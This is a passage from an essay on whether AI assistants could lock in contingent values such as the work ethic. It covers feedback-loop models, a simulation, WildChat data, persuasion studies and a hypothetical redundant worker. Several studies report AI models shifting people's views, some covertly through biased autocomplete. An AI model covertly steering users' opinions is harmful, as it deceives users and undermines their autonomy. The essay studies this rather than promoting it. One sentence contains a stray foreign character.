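A hundred people reach the lock-in threshold if they and the AI each give the other's opinion a tenth of its stated weight. With a million people, a thousandth is enough. Lock-in therefore looks almost inevitable for a popular assistant, assuming the AI adds up people's confidence as if each had formed their view independently. If it averaged their views instead, the weight it gives each person, λ₁, would be 1/(N − 1). The number of people would then cancel out, and lock-in would require people to give the AI's answer more than its full stated weight. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

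To see how the loop might work in ordinary language, they had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round, the authority read everyone's opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then updated their own. Another topic was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions on it began in two camps, with an average near the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one end. Opinions on the other topics also finished near an extreme.

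The simulation is weak evidence about people because all the participants were copies of one model, with instructions about how far to trust the authority. It also introduced no new evidence to test whether their views could still change, so it shows that they converged but not that the result was hard to reverse.

The study's real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, which might happen if each version fed users' own ideas back to them. When the researchers followed the most active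 users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The evidence is also hard to apply to values, because the measure tracks which ideas people mention, not what they think of them. A thousand users who all asked about abortion would score as very uniform even if they disagreed completely.

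### From facts to values

The theorem about false beliefs does not directly apply to values. A lake has a true depth, and measurements cluster around it. If moral realism is true, something similar may hold for ethics, and a feedback loop that drowns out new evidence could leave everyone confidently wrong about ethics. The group could not be wrong in this way if people make their own values, because there would be no correct answer.

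The double counting could still happen. People often take wide agreement as a sign that a view is reasonable. Someone who doubts that idleness is shameful might ask an assistant, hear that most people respect hard work, and become less doubtful. The assistant would then learn from her new answer. Both would be more confident without having discovered anything about idleness. On this view of values, the harm is that the first opinions to enter the loop determine what everyone thinks later, and experience, such as a restful week, can't change it.

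Values also have some protection from this loop that estimates lack, because people with different lives need not agree about something like rest, whereas people measuring the same lake should eventually agree. A woman who keeps the Sabbath will probably not give it up on learning that most users work on Saturdays. So people may trust an AI less about values than about facts, which would keep the product below 1. The loop seems most dangerous for values that people hold loosely and justify by pointing to what everyone thinks.

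### How far AI moves people's views

Both models depend on people changing their minds because of what an AI tells them. An AI that openly tries to persuade people often succeeds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political questions with AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and in one of the paper's studies 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained a month later.

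Humans can也 shift people's opinions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot arguing for immigration with a video of a human advocate. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on the study's scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot differs in its reach, since a popular one can hold a separate conversation with each of several hundred million people.

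Hidden persuasion has produced mixed results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

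*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a longer experiment that found a much smaller effect. It concerned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, so it is one of the few studies on a topic close to the work ethic. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed the vote on a proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, while a single open conversation would have changed it by 21 points. The researchers suggest that their choice of model and instructions may partly explain the small effect. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that the effect of one intense conversation builds up over weeks of ordinary use.

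Most of these studies measured opinions about policies, which can change while a person's values stay the same. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closer to measuring values. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings. Those it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were at 7.0 two weeks later.

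These results may overstate the chatbot's influence. It always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something again, even without persuasion. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small and consisted of young adults recruited through a university in Hong Kong.

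An AI assistant may shift people's values even when it is not trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In the second of three rounds, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Those who talked with a model then gave more weight to personal interests, especially their own advancement, and less to their ties with others. All three models moved people in similar directions. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

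A shift that fades within one task cannot lock in values by itself. If someone consults an assistant many times a day, each use might renew the shift before it fades, but the experiment did not test this. Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that participants' values became more alike, so pushing people in the same direction does not necessarily make their values uniform.

Assistants could even divide people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that people choose models that suit their politics, and that their feedback then makes the models more different. That would reduce the risk of locking in a single set of values worldwide, but each political group might still become stuck in its own.

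None of these experiments follows the whole loop, in which an AI changes people's opinions, those opinions train the next AI, and that AI changes people's opinions again. A company with its own assistant could study this loop by randomly giving some users a version that had not learned from recent conversations. The present evidence supports taking the mechanism seriously, but it gives no good estimate of its strength, because nobody can estimate a realistic α or λ₂ from a nine-minute chat about politics.

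### Drift and competition

If developers kept AI from locking in anyone's values, those values would keep changing, and not necessarily for the better. Some value drift, meaning change that nobody chose, is random, and some comes from competition, which spreads values that help their holders gain resources.

Carlsmith worries about the second kind. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) points out that competition rewards power, and that people can often gain power by giving up something good, such as leisure, beauty or concern for the weak. He compares the result to a demanding job that allows just enough holiday to keep people working.

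Suppose that people who never rest own 1 percent of a society's wealth, and that their wealth grows by 5 percent a year. Everyone else takes holidays, and their wealth grows by 3 percent. After about 240 years, the tireless group will own half of everything, even though nobody has changed their mind about idleness or argued for the change. If the group consists of AI systems that need no rest, the difference in growth could be much larger.

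Competition might not work this way after AGI. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals are. A group that loved holidays could then have its AI systems work all night while its members went to the beach, so its values would not put it at a disadvantage. But the group would still fall behind if it was unwilling to reinvest as much as its rivals, because wealth spent on holidays does not grow.

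Even a society that had locked in its values might drift from them. In a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, the researcher Wei Dai imagines a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much, but the design produces something else. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so a vote among them would not catch the error. Finnveden largely agrees, and replies that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. That would catch some shared flaws, but nobody could be sure it had caught them all.

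Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses two ways values could stop changing. One power might take over and freeze its own values, or competition might go on until the fittest values had won. A policy that prevents one can bring about the other. For example, a world government strong enough to stop those who never tire from buying up everything would also be strong enough to impose its own view of holidays.

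### Fixing only the means of revision

MacAskill thinks people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values, which he accepts is paradoxical. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period of safety, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would debate what a good future looks like before doing anything irreversible. Its rules would protect free speech, variety and political experiment, and leave the conclusions open. Similarly, one of the goals that Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could preserve is that people should go on making important decisions democratically.

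Hanson objects that any power able to enforce a long reflection could also end it on its own terms. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under open competition, and suspects that many supporters of regulation want to protect the values they already hold. His objection is strongest against a world government and weaker against narrow rules that many separate bodies can check, such as a rule that an assistant must not deceive people about how it is influencing them.

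Rules for changing the rules can themselves contain contingent values. In 1787, the drafters of the United States Constitution included in Article V, which sets out how to amend the document, a ban on changing the clause that protected the import of slaves before 1808. They presented this ban as part of the procedure, but it protected one side's interests. An AI built in 1956 to follow the decisions of American voters would similarly have followed an electorate that excluded most Black citizens in many Southern states.

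Advanced AI would create a new way to lock in contingent values. If people can create digital minds with whatever convictions they like, and those minds can vote, the side that creates the most wins every election. Under a constitution that guaranteed only majority rule, that side could then lock in its values without breaking any rules. To prevent this, whoever drafts the constitution would have to decide in advance who may create voters, and that decision would inevitably rely on some of their own values.

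The slave-trade clause's one merit was that it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day the Constitution allowed. Forethought's *better futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. These seem safer than permanent rules because a mistake in them lasts only until the next renewal. But a commitment could expire during something like China's Cultural Revolution, when the people in charge would be eager to replace it with a permanent rule of their own.

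For an assistant, a temporary commitment might mean that its developers' choices on disputed questions expire every few years unless people vote to renew them. The choices built into the 1956 machine would have come up for renewal in 1961, after its advice had already influenced many of the voters. A fairer vote would have given separate attention to people who had never used the machine and to people who were affected by its advice but had no say in it. The first group would become harder to find with each vote, as fewer people managed without the machine.

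## The three answers tested on the work ethic

### Pay or a free Monday

Suppose an English town had an assistant that advised people about work, and its developers retrained it in 1750 and again in 1850. The figures in this example are invented, though they move in the direction that the real history did. In both years, the developers ask the town's workers to choose between another day's pay and a free Monday. In 1750, 30 percent choose the pay. In 1850, 70 percent do. The score of the pay minus the score of the free Monday is then

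1750: ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85

1850: ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ +0.85

A system that learned current values in 1750 and never updated them would still assume in 1850 that seven workers in ten wanted their Mondays free. It would tell a weaver who was saving for a clock to stay at home on Mondays. Its average penalty for predicting the workers' choices would have risen from 0.61 to 0.95, worse than the 0.69 from tossing a coin, so anyone who checked would have noticed. If the developers pooled the new answers with an equal number of old ones, the estimated gap would be 0, which is wrong for both centuries.

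Retraining on the new answers alone would fix the predictions, and the assistant would start recommending the extra day's work. But the new score gives no hint of why people switched. Any of these changes could have moved the gap by 1.7 points:

- Bread became dearer, and families could no longer manage without Monday's wage.
- Shops began to sell tea, sugar and clocks, so a day's wage bought more that workers wanted.
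- Mills fined or dismissed anyone who stayed away on a Monday.
- Workers came to feel that an idle Monday was shameful.

Only the last is a change in what people value, since the others changed the terms on which they chose. A system that idealizes people's values needs to know which kind of change occurred. In principle, one could test this by offering the workers of 1850 the prices, goods and rules of 1750 and asking again whether they would take the pay. If only 30 percent would, their tastes never changed. If 70 percent still would, the change in tastes accounts for the whole shift, and if 50 percent would, it accounts for about half.

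We can't run this test on workers who have died, and it would be imperfect even if we could. A man who had spent thirty years in a mill might take the pay only because he no longer knew how to spend a free Monday. The historical evidence suggests that the answer varied among workers. In Allen and Weisdorf's study, farm labourers needed the money, while London builders had some to spare.

The ideal adviser's recommendation would vary too. It would tell the labourer to take the pay, while recognising that he would prefer a higher wage and a day off. It would tell the mill hand to turn up and avoid the fine, though she wants Monday off without a fine. Both may value free time as much as their great-grandparents did. The ashamed worker is a harder case, because the adviser would have to predict whether her shame would survive learning that the mill owner had helped to pay for her Sunday school.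 The answer might differ from one careful person to the next, as it did for Ruth and Daniel.

A system designed to leave room for legitimate change would have been neutral about whether people should work on Mondays, but it would have objected to much of what employers did. The thin rule against deception, isolation and needless obstacles to turning back would have required employers to let workers see an accurate clock, which some mill managers in Thompson's account did not do. Employers could still have set regular hours and fines if they announced them before hiring anyone. Where the machinery allowed it, they would have had to let people refuse Monday work without losing the rest of the week. Schools could have taught punctuality along with reading, but they would also have had to tell pupils that their grandparents kept Saint Monday, and why. They could not have followed William Temple's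 proposal to put children to work before they had known anything else.

An assistant could have enforced very little of this, though it could have told a mill hand the right time. The rule would probably not have stopped the shift in values, because plenty of people might have knowingly given up their Mondays off to buy tea. It would also have done nothing for the farm labourer, who was poor but had not been deceived or shut in.

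### Keep it, revise it or drop it

Employers in 1850 wanted more labour than workers were used to giving. AI can now do a growing share of paid work, and employers may soon want less labour. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of American adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 83 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. If they are right, people will have to decide what to do with the work ethic, a value that suited a shortage of workers.

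In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off and could share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. He viewed this with some dread because he thought people had "been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". He feared a general nervous breakdown like the one he thought he saw among well-off wives with nothing to do.

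Keynes was a reviser. He expected everybody to need some work to be contented, and thought three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". He wanted people to give up the love of money and the habit of always putting off enjoyment, so he was attacking thrift far more than diligence. He also thought it was too soon to give these up, because avarice would remain useful for at least another hundred years, and people would have to go on pretending it was a virtue until then.

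This means part of the work ethic would expire in about 2030. Incomes in Britain have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. They may think hard work is a duty, want more goods than he imagined, or have employers who don't offer shorter hours, which is the same problem as with the free Monday. His plan also requires people to hold a value while believing it false, which would be hard if Korsgaard's objection to Morris is right.

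Malesic (2018), in *When Work and Meaning Part Ways*, would drop the work ethic. Americans learn that hard work earns dignity, character and purpose, but he argues that jobs often provide none of them. A slaughterhouse worker gains social standing but may lose the right to go to the bathroom during a shift. Nurses and teachers, whose work plainly matters, burn out at high rates. Better working conditions would raise labor costs and lead employers to automate sooner. Lamy (2026), in *AI and the end of the “work value”*, adds that the link between human dignity and productive activity is fairly recent.

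If the link is recent, people once lived without it, and perhaps they can again. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman quotes a similar comparison by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life without hunting would be meaningless, but people today do not feel that way. But people today never lost hunting themselves, as the Crow, a Native American people of the northern plains, did. Malesic retells the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of how the Crow built their culture around buffalo hunting and bravery in war, until settlers killed off the buffalo and the government confined them to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told a historian decades later that "after this nothing happened."

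Malesic takes hope from the story, because Plenty Coups found a way forward by reviving a minor Crow virtue, the chickadee's ability to learn from the successes and failures of others. But the story supports the pessimists at least as well. A value can be an accident that later generations easily do without and still be irreplaceable for someone who has built a life on it. Scripter (2026) makes this argument in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* He accepts that people can find meaning in families, hobbies and civic life, as the philosopher John Danaher and others point out. But he argues that history forms the activities that give a particular life its meaning, so a person who loses one cannot simply pick another, especially while most neighbours still have jobs. On this view, the contingency of the work ethic is a reason to be careful with it.

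Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, gives the work ethic "two cheers". She accepts that it is modern, with roots in eighteenth-century England, and that people can live meaningful lives without it, but she worries about what would replace it. Everyone needs the respect of their peers, and work lets people earn it "from what we do, not who we know, or who we are". She looks at three groups who got their standing elsewhere. Courtiers at Versailles fought over who could wear which hat in front of a duke. Upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s raised money for the opera and the hospital, and one admitted that the satisfying part was the "illusion of being useful". Working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston cared little about their jobs and lived for a warm circle of relatives and friends, who mercilessly bullied boys for doing well at school.

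This is a good defence of a contingent value because it rests on what the value does for people now, not on where it came from. The three cases are weaker as evidence, because something other than the lack of a work ethic may have made these groups clannish. The courtiers inherited a feudal hierarchy, the women had grown up with no expectation of a career, and the Bostonians were poor and had reason to distrust outsiders. The argument also supports only part of the ethic, since chess clubs and amateur orchestras judge strangers by skill too, without anyone having to be paid.

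### Whether riches could make up for it

An economist posting on the forum LessWrong as Tim H has tried to work out what people would lose. *What if people value their work mattering?* (2026) assumes that people care about two things, how much they consume and how much difference their labour makes. It measures the difference by labour's marginal product, the extra output from a little more human work. Capital can either run by itself or help people produce things:

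output = A × (capital running by itself) + output of people working with the rest

Once *A*, the productivity of full automation, passes a threshold, owners move capital from the second use to the first, and each person's work makes less difference.

In a simple example, each worker has one unit of capital, capital and labour count equally in the human part, and all output is shared equally. The threshold is then 0.5. If *A* rises from 0.5 to 5, consumption per person rises from 1 to about 5, and the marginal product of labour falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If a worker can swap one good for the other, so that her welfare is their sum, her welfare dips from 1.5 to 1.41 and then climbs to 5.1. If she needs both, her welfare could be their harmonic mean, an average that one very low figure drags down. It then falls from 0.67 to 0.10, although she consumes about five times as much. The post also describes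 a middle case, in which some automation is better than none but too much makes everybody worse off.

The model shows only that the loss could outweigh the gain. Marginal product is also a crude measure of how much someone matters, as the post admits. For example, a father matters to his daughter regardless of how much his labour adds to national output.

For contingent values, the important assumption is that people will still wish to matter. One commenter asked whether anyone would ban AI from a field where it was solving every problem, just so that people would feel needed. Someone conceded in reply that such a ban would be hard to justify, which suggests that some of the worry is attachment to the way things are. But in another comment, someone imagined grandchildren born with a need for meaningful work into a world with no problems left to solve, and recoiled from altering them so that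 they no longer minded. Designing the wish away would be an extreme case of the change without consent that the third target is meant to prevent.

Companies may also have a reason to weaken the wish. In the model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), just showing that a machine can do a job makes it less meaningful to the people who still do it. A developer can profit from demonstrating the machine in public before licensing it, because this makes the human alternative less attractive. Unlike the mill owner of 1830, who gained when workers thought their labour a duty, a company selling automation may gain when workers think it pointless.

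### What people lose besides income

In the 1930s, the psychologist Marie Jahoda studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, she came to think that jobs provide several things besides money, including a structure for the day. People who have followed timetables since kindergarten may be unable to organise their own time. The weaver Cornelius Ashworth kept no fixed hours and had no such difficulty. Part of what the unemployed lose may therefore be a structure that industrial training taught them to need.

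*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. In an Australian study, money worries were the strongest predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing. Status, time structure and a sense of shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact did not. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as cheerful from day to day as people with jobs but are much less satisfied with their lives. Job loss can also cause severe physical harm. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, the death rate among those who lost their jobs was 79 percent higher in the first year.

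In a German study, unemployed people's satisfaction with life rose significantly when they reached retirement age and became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23 percent drop in depression at early retirement age. The main change was that other people, and perhaps the retirees themselves, no longer expected them to work. This fits van Hoorn and Maseland's finding that unemployment hurts more in historically Protestant societies, but it is better evidence about the cause because it compares the same people before and after retirement.

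Between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners in the American and Swedish studies kept working, which seems to show that people want to work even when they don't need the money. But when Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Only a fifth said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120 percent of their salary. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because lottery winners who keep working get both the prize and the wage, whereas Jacobs asked people to choose between their wage and the guaranteed income. Jacobs's question was also hypothetical.

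Jacobs also found that people want different things from a job. A third valued theirs mainly for its own sake, 26 percent mainly for the money, and the rest for social contact or status. If they had an income without the job, 79 percent of those who worked mainly for money would turn to leisure or travel, while 57 percent of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or look after someone. A single default answer about losing a job would therefore be wrong for many users.

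### A man without a job

Colin, a hypothetical user, is 54. He handled insurance claims for 28 years, until his employer gave the work to an AI system last spring. His redundancy money will last another year. He tells an assistant that he is no use to anyone without a job.

Under all three targets, the assistant would begin the same way. It would find out whether he was thinking of harming himself, because losing a job raises the risk of suicide. It would ask about money and help him claim any benefits he was due. It would not agree that he was worthless, nor promise that his old job was coming back.

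An assistant that followed his current values would accept that he wants to earn his keep. "You want to be working again," it might write, "so let's look at who still needs someone who can read a difficult claim." It would help him apply for jobs and plan his mornings. This is respectful, and it may be just what he needs. But it doesn't question his belief that a man without a job is no use, and if employers have stopped hiring people for such work, every rejection will seem to confirm that belief.

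An assistant that aimed at idealized values would examine the belief. It might ask whether Colin thinks his retired brother is useless, and tell him about the unemployed Germans who felt better once they were classified as pensioners. Colin might conclude that he has been judging himself by a rule he would never apply to anyone else. Or he might reply that his brother earned his rest with 45 years of work, and that he has not. Since that answer is consistent and well informed, an assistant that kept pressing him would be promoting its own idea of who Colin should be.

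The third kind of assistant would help with the applications and leave the larger question open. It might suggest, as an experiment, spending two hours a week somewhere that people would rely on him, such as an advice centre that helps with insurance forms. Chan and colleagues cite benefits from volunteering for as little as an hour or two a week, though mostly among older adults, and healthier people may be more likely to volunteer. The assistant would mention that people disagree about how much a job should matter, avoid pushing him towards any conclusion while he was low, and ask him again in a month. If its maker also sold the system that replaced him, it should tell him so, because he would have good reason to discount that company's assurances that jobs are overrated.

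Different facts would change each answer:

| Target | What the assistant does with Colin's belief | What would change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | Accepts it and helps him find work | He mainly misses the wage, or feels quite differently from one week to the next |
| Idealized values | Tests it against the evidence and his other convictions | The belief survives the test, or he misses purpose and routine more than other people's respect |
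| Room for change | Leaves it open and helps him try other ways of living | He has nothing else he could realistically try, or trying it would cost him his chance of going back |

The share of jobs that AI takes matters under every target. Unemployment hurts less where it is common, so if AI took most jobs at once, Colin's shame might fade without help from any assistant. If it took only some, he would still live among people who ask what he does for a living, and his shame might persist.

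The three assistants would differ most if Colin said a year later that he no longer wanted a job. The first would cancel the job alerts. The second would ask whether he would still feel this way with better information and better options. The third would ask how he came to feel this way, since he could say the same thing after a good year at the advice centre or after two hundred rejections. Jacobs found that workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it. The survey cannot show why, but some of them may value the job less because they expect to lose it.

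Colin is still alive, unlike the workers of 1850, so someone could test him by offering him his old job on the old terms. Refusing would probably mean his values had changed, while accepting would most likely mean he had only given up hope of getting the job back.
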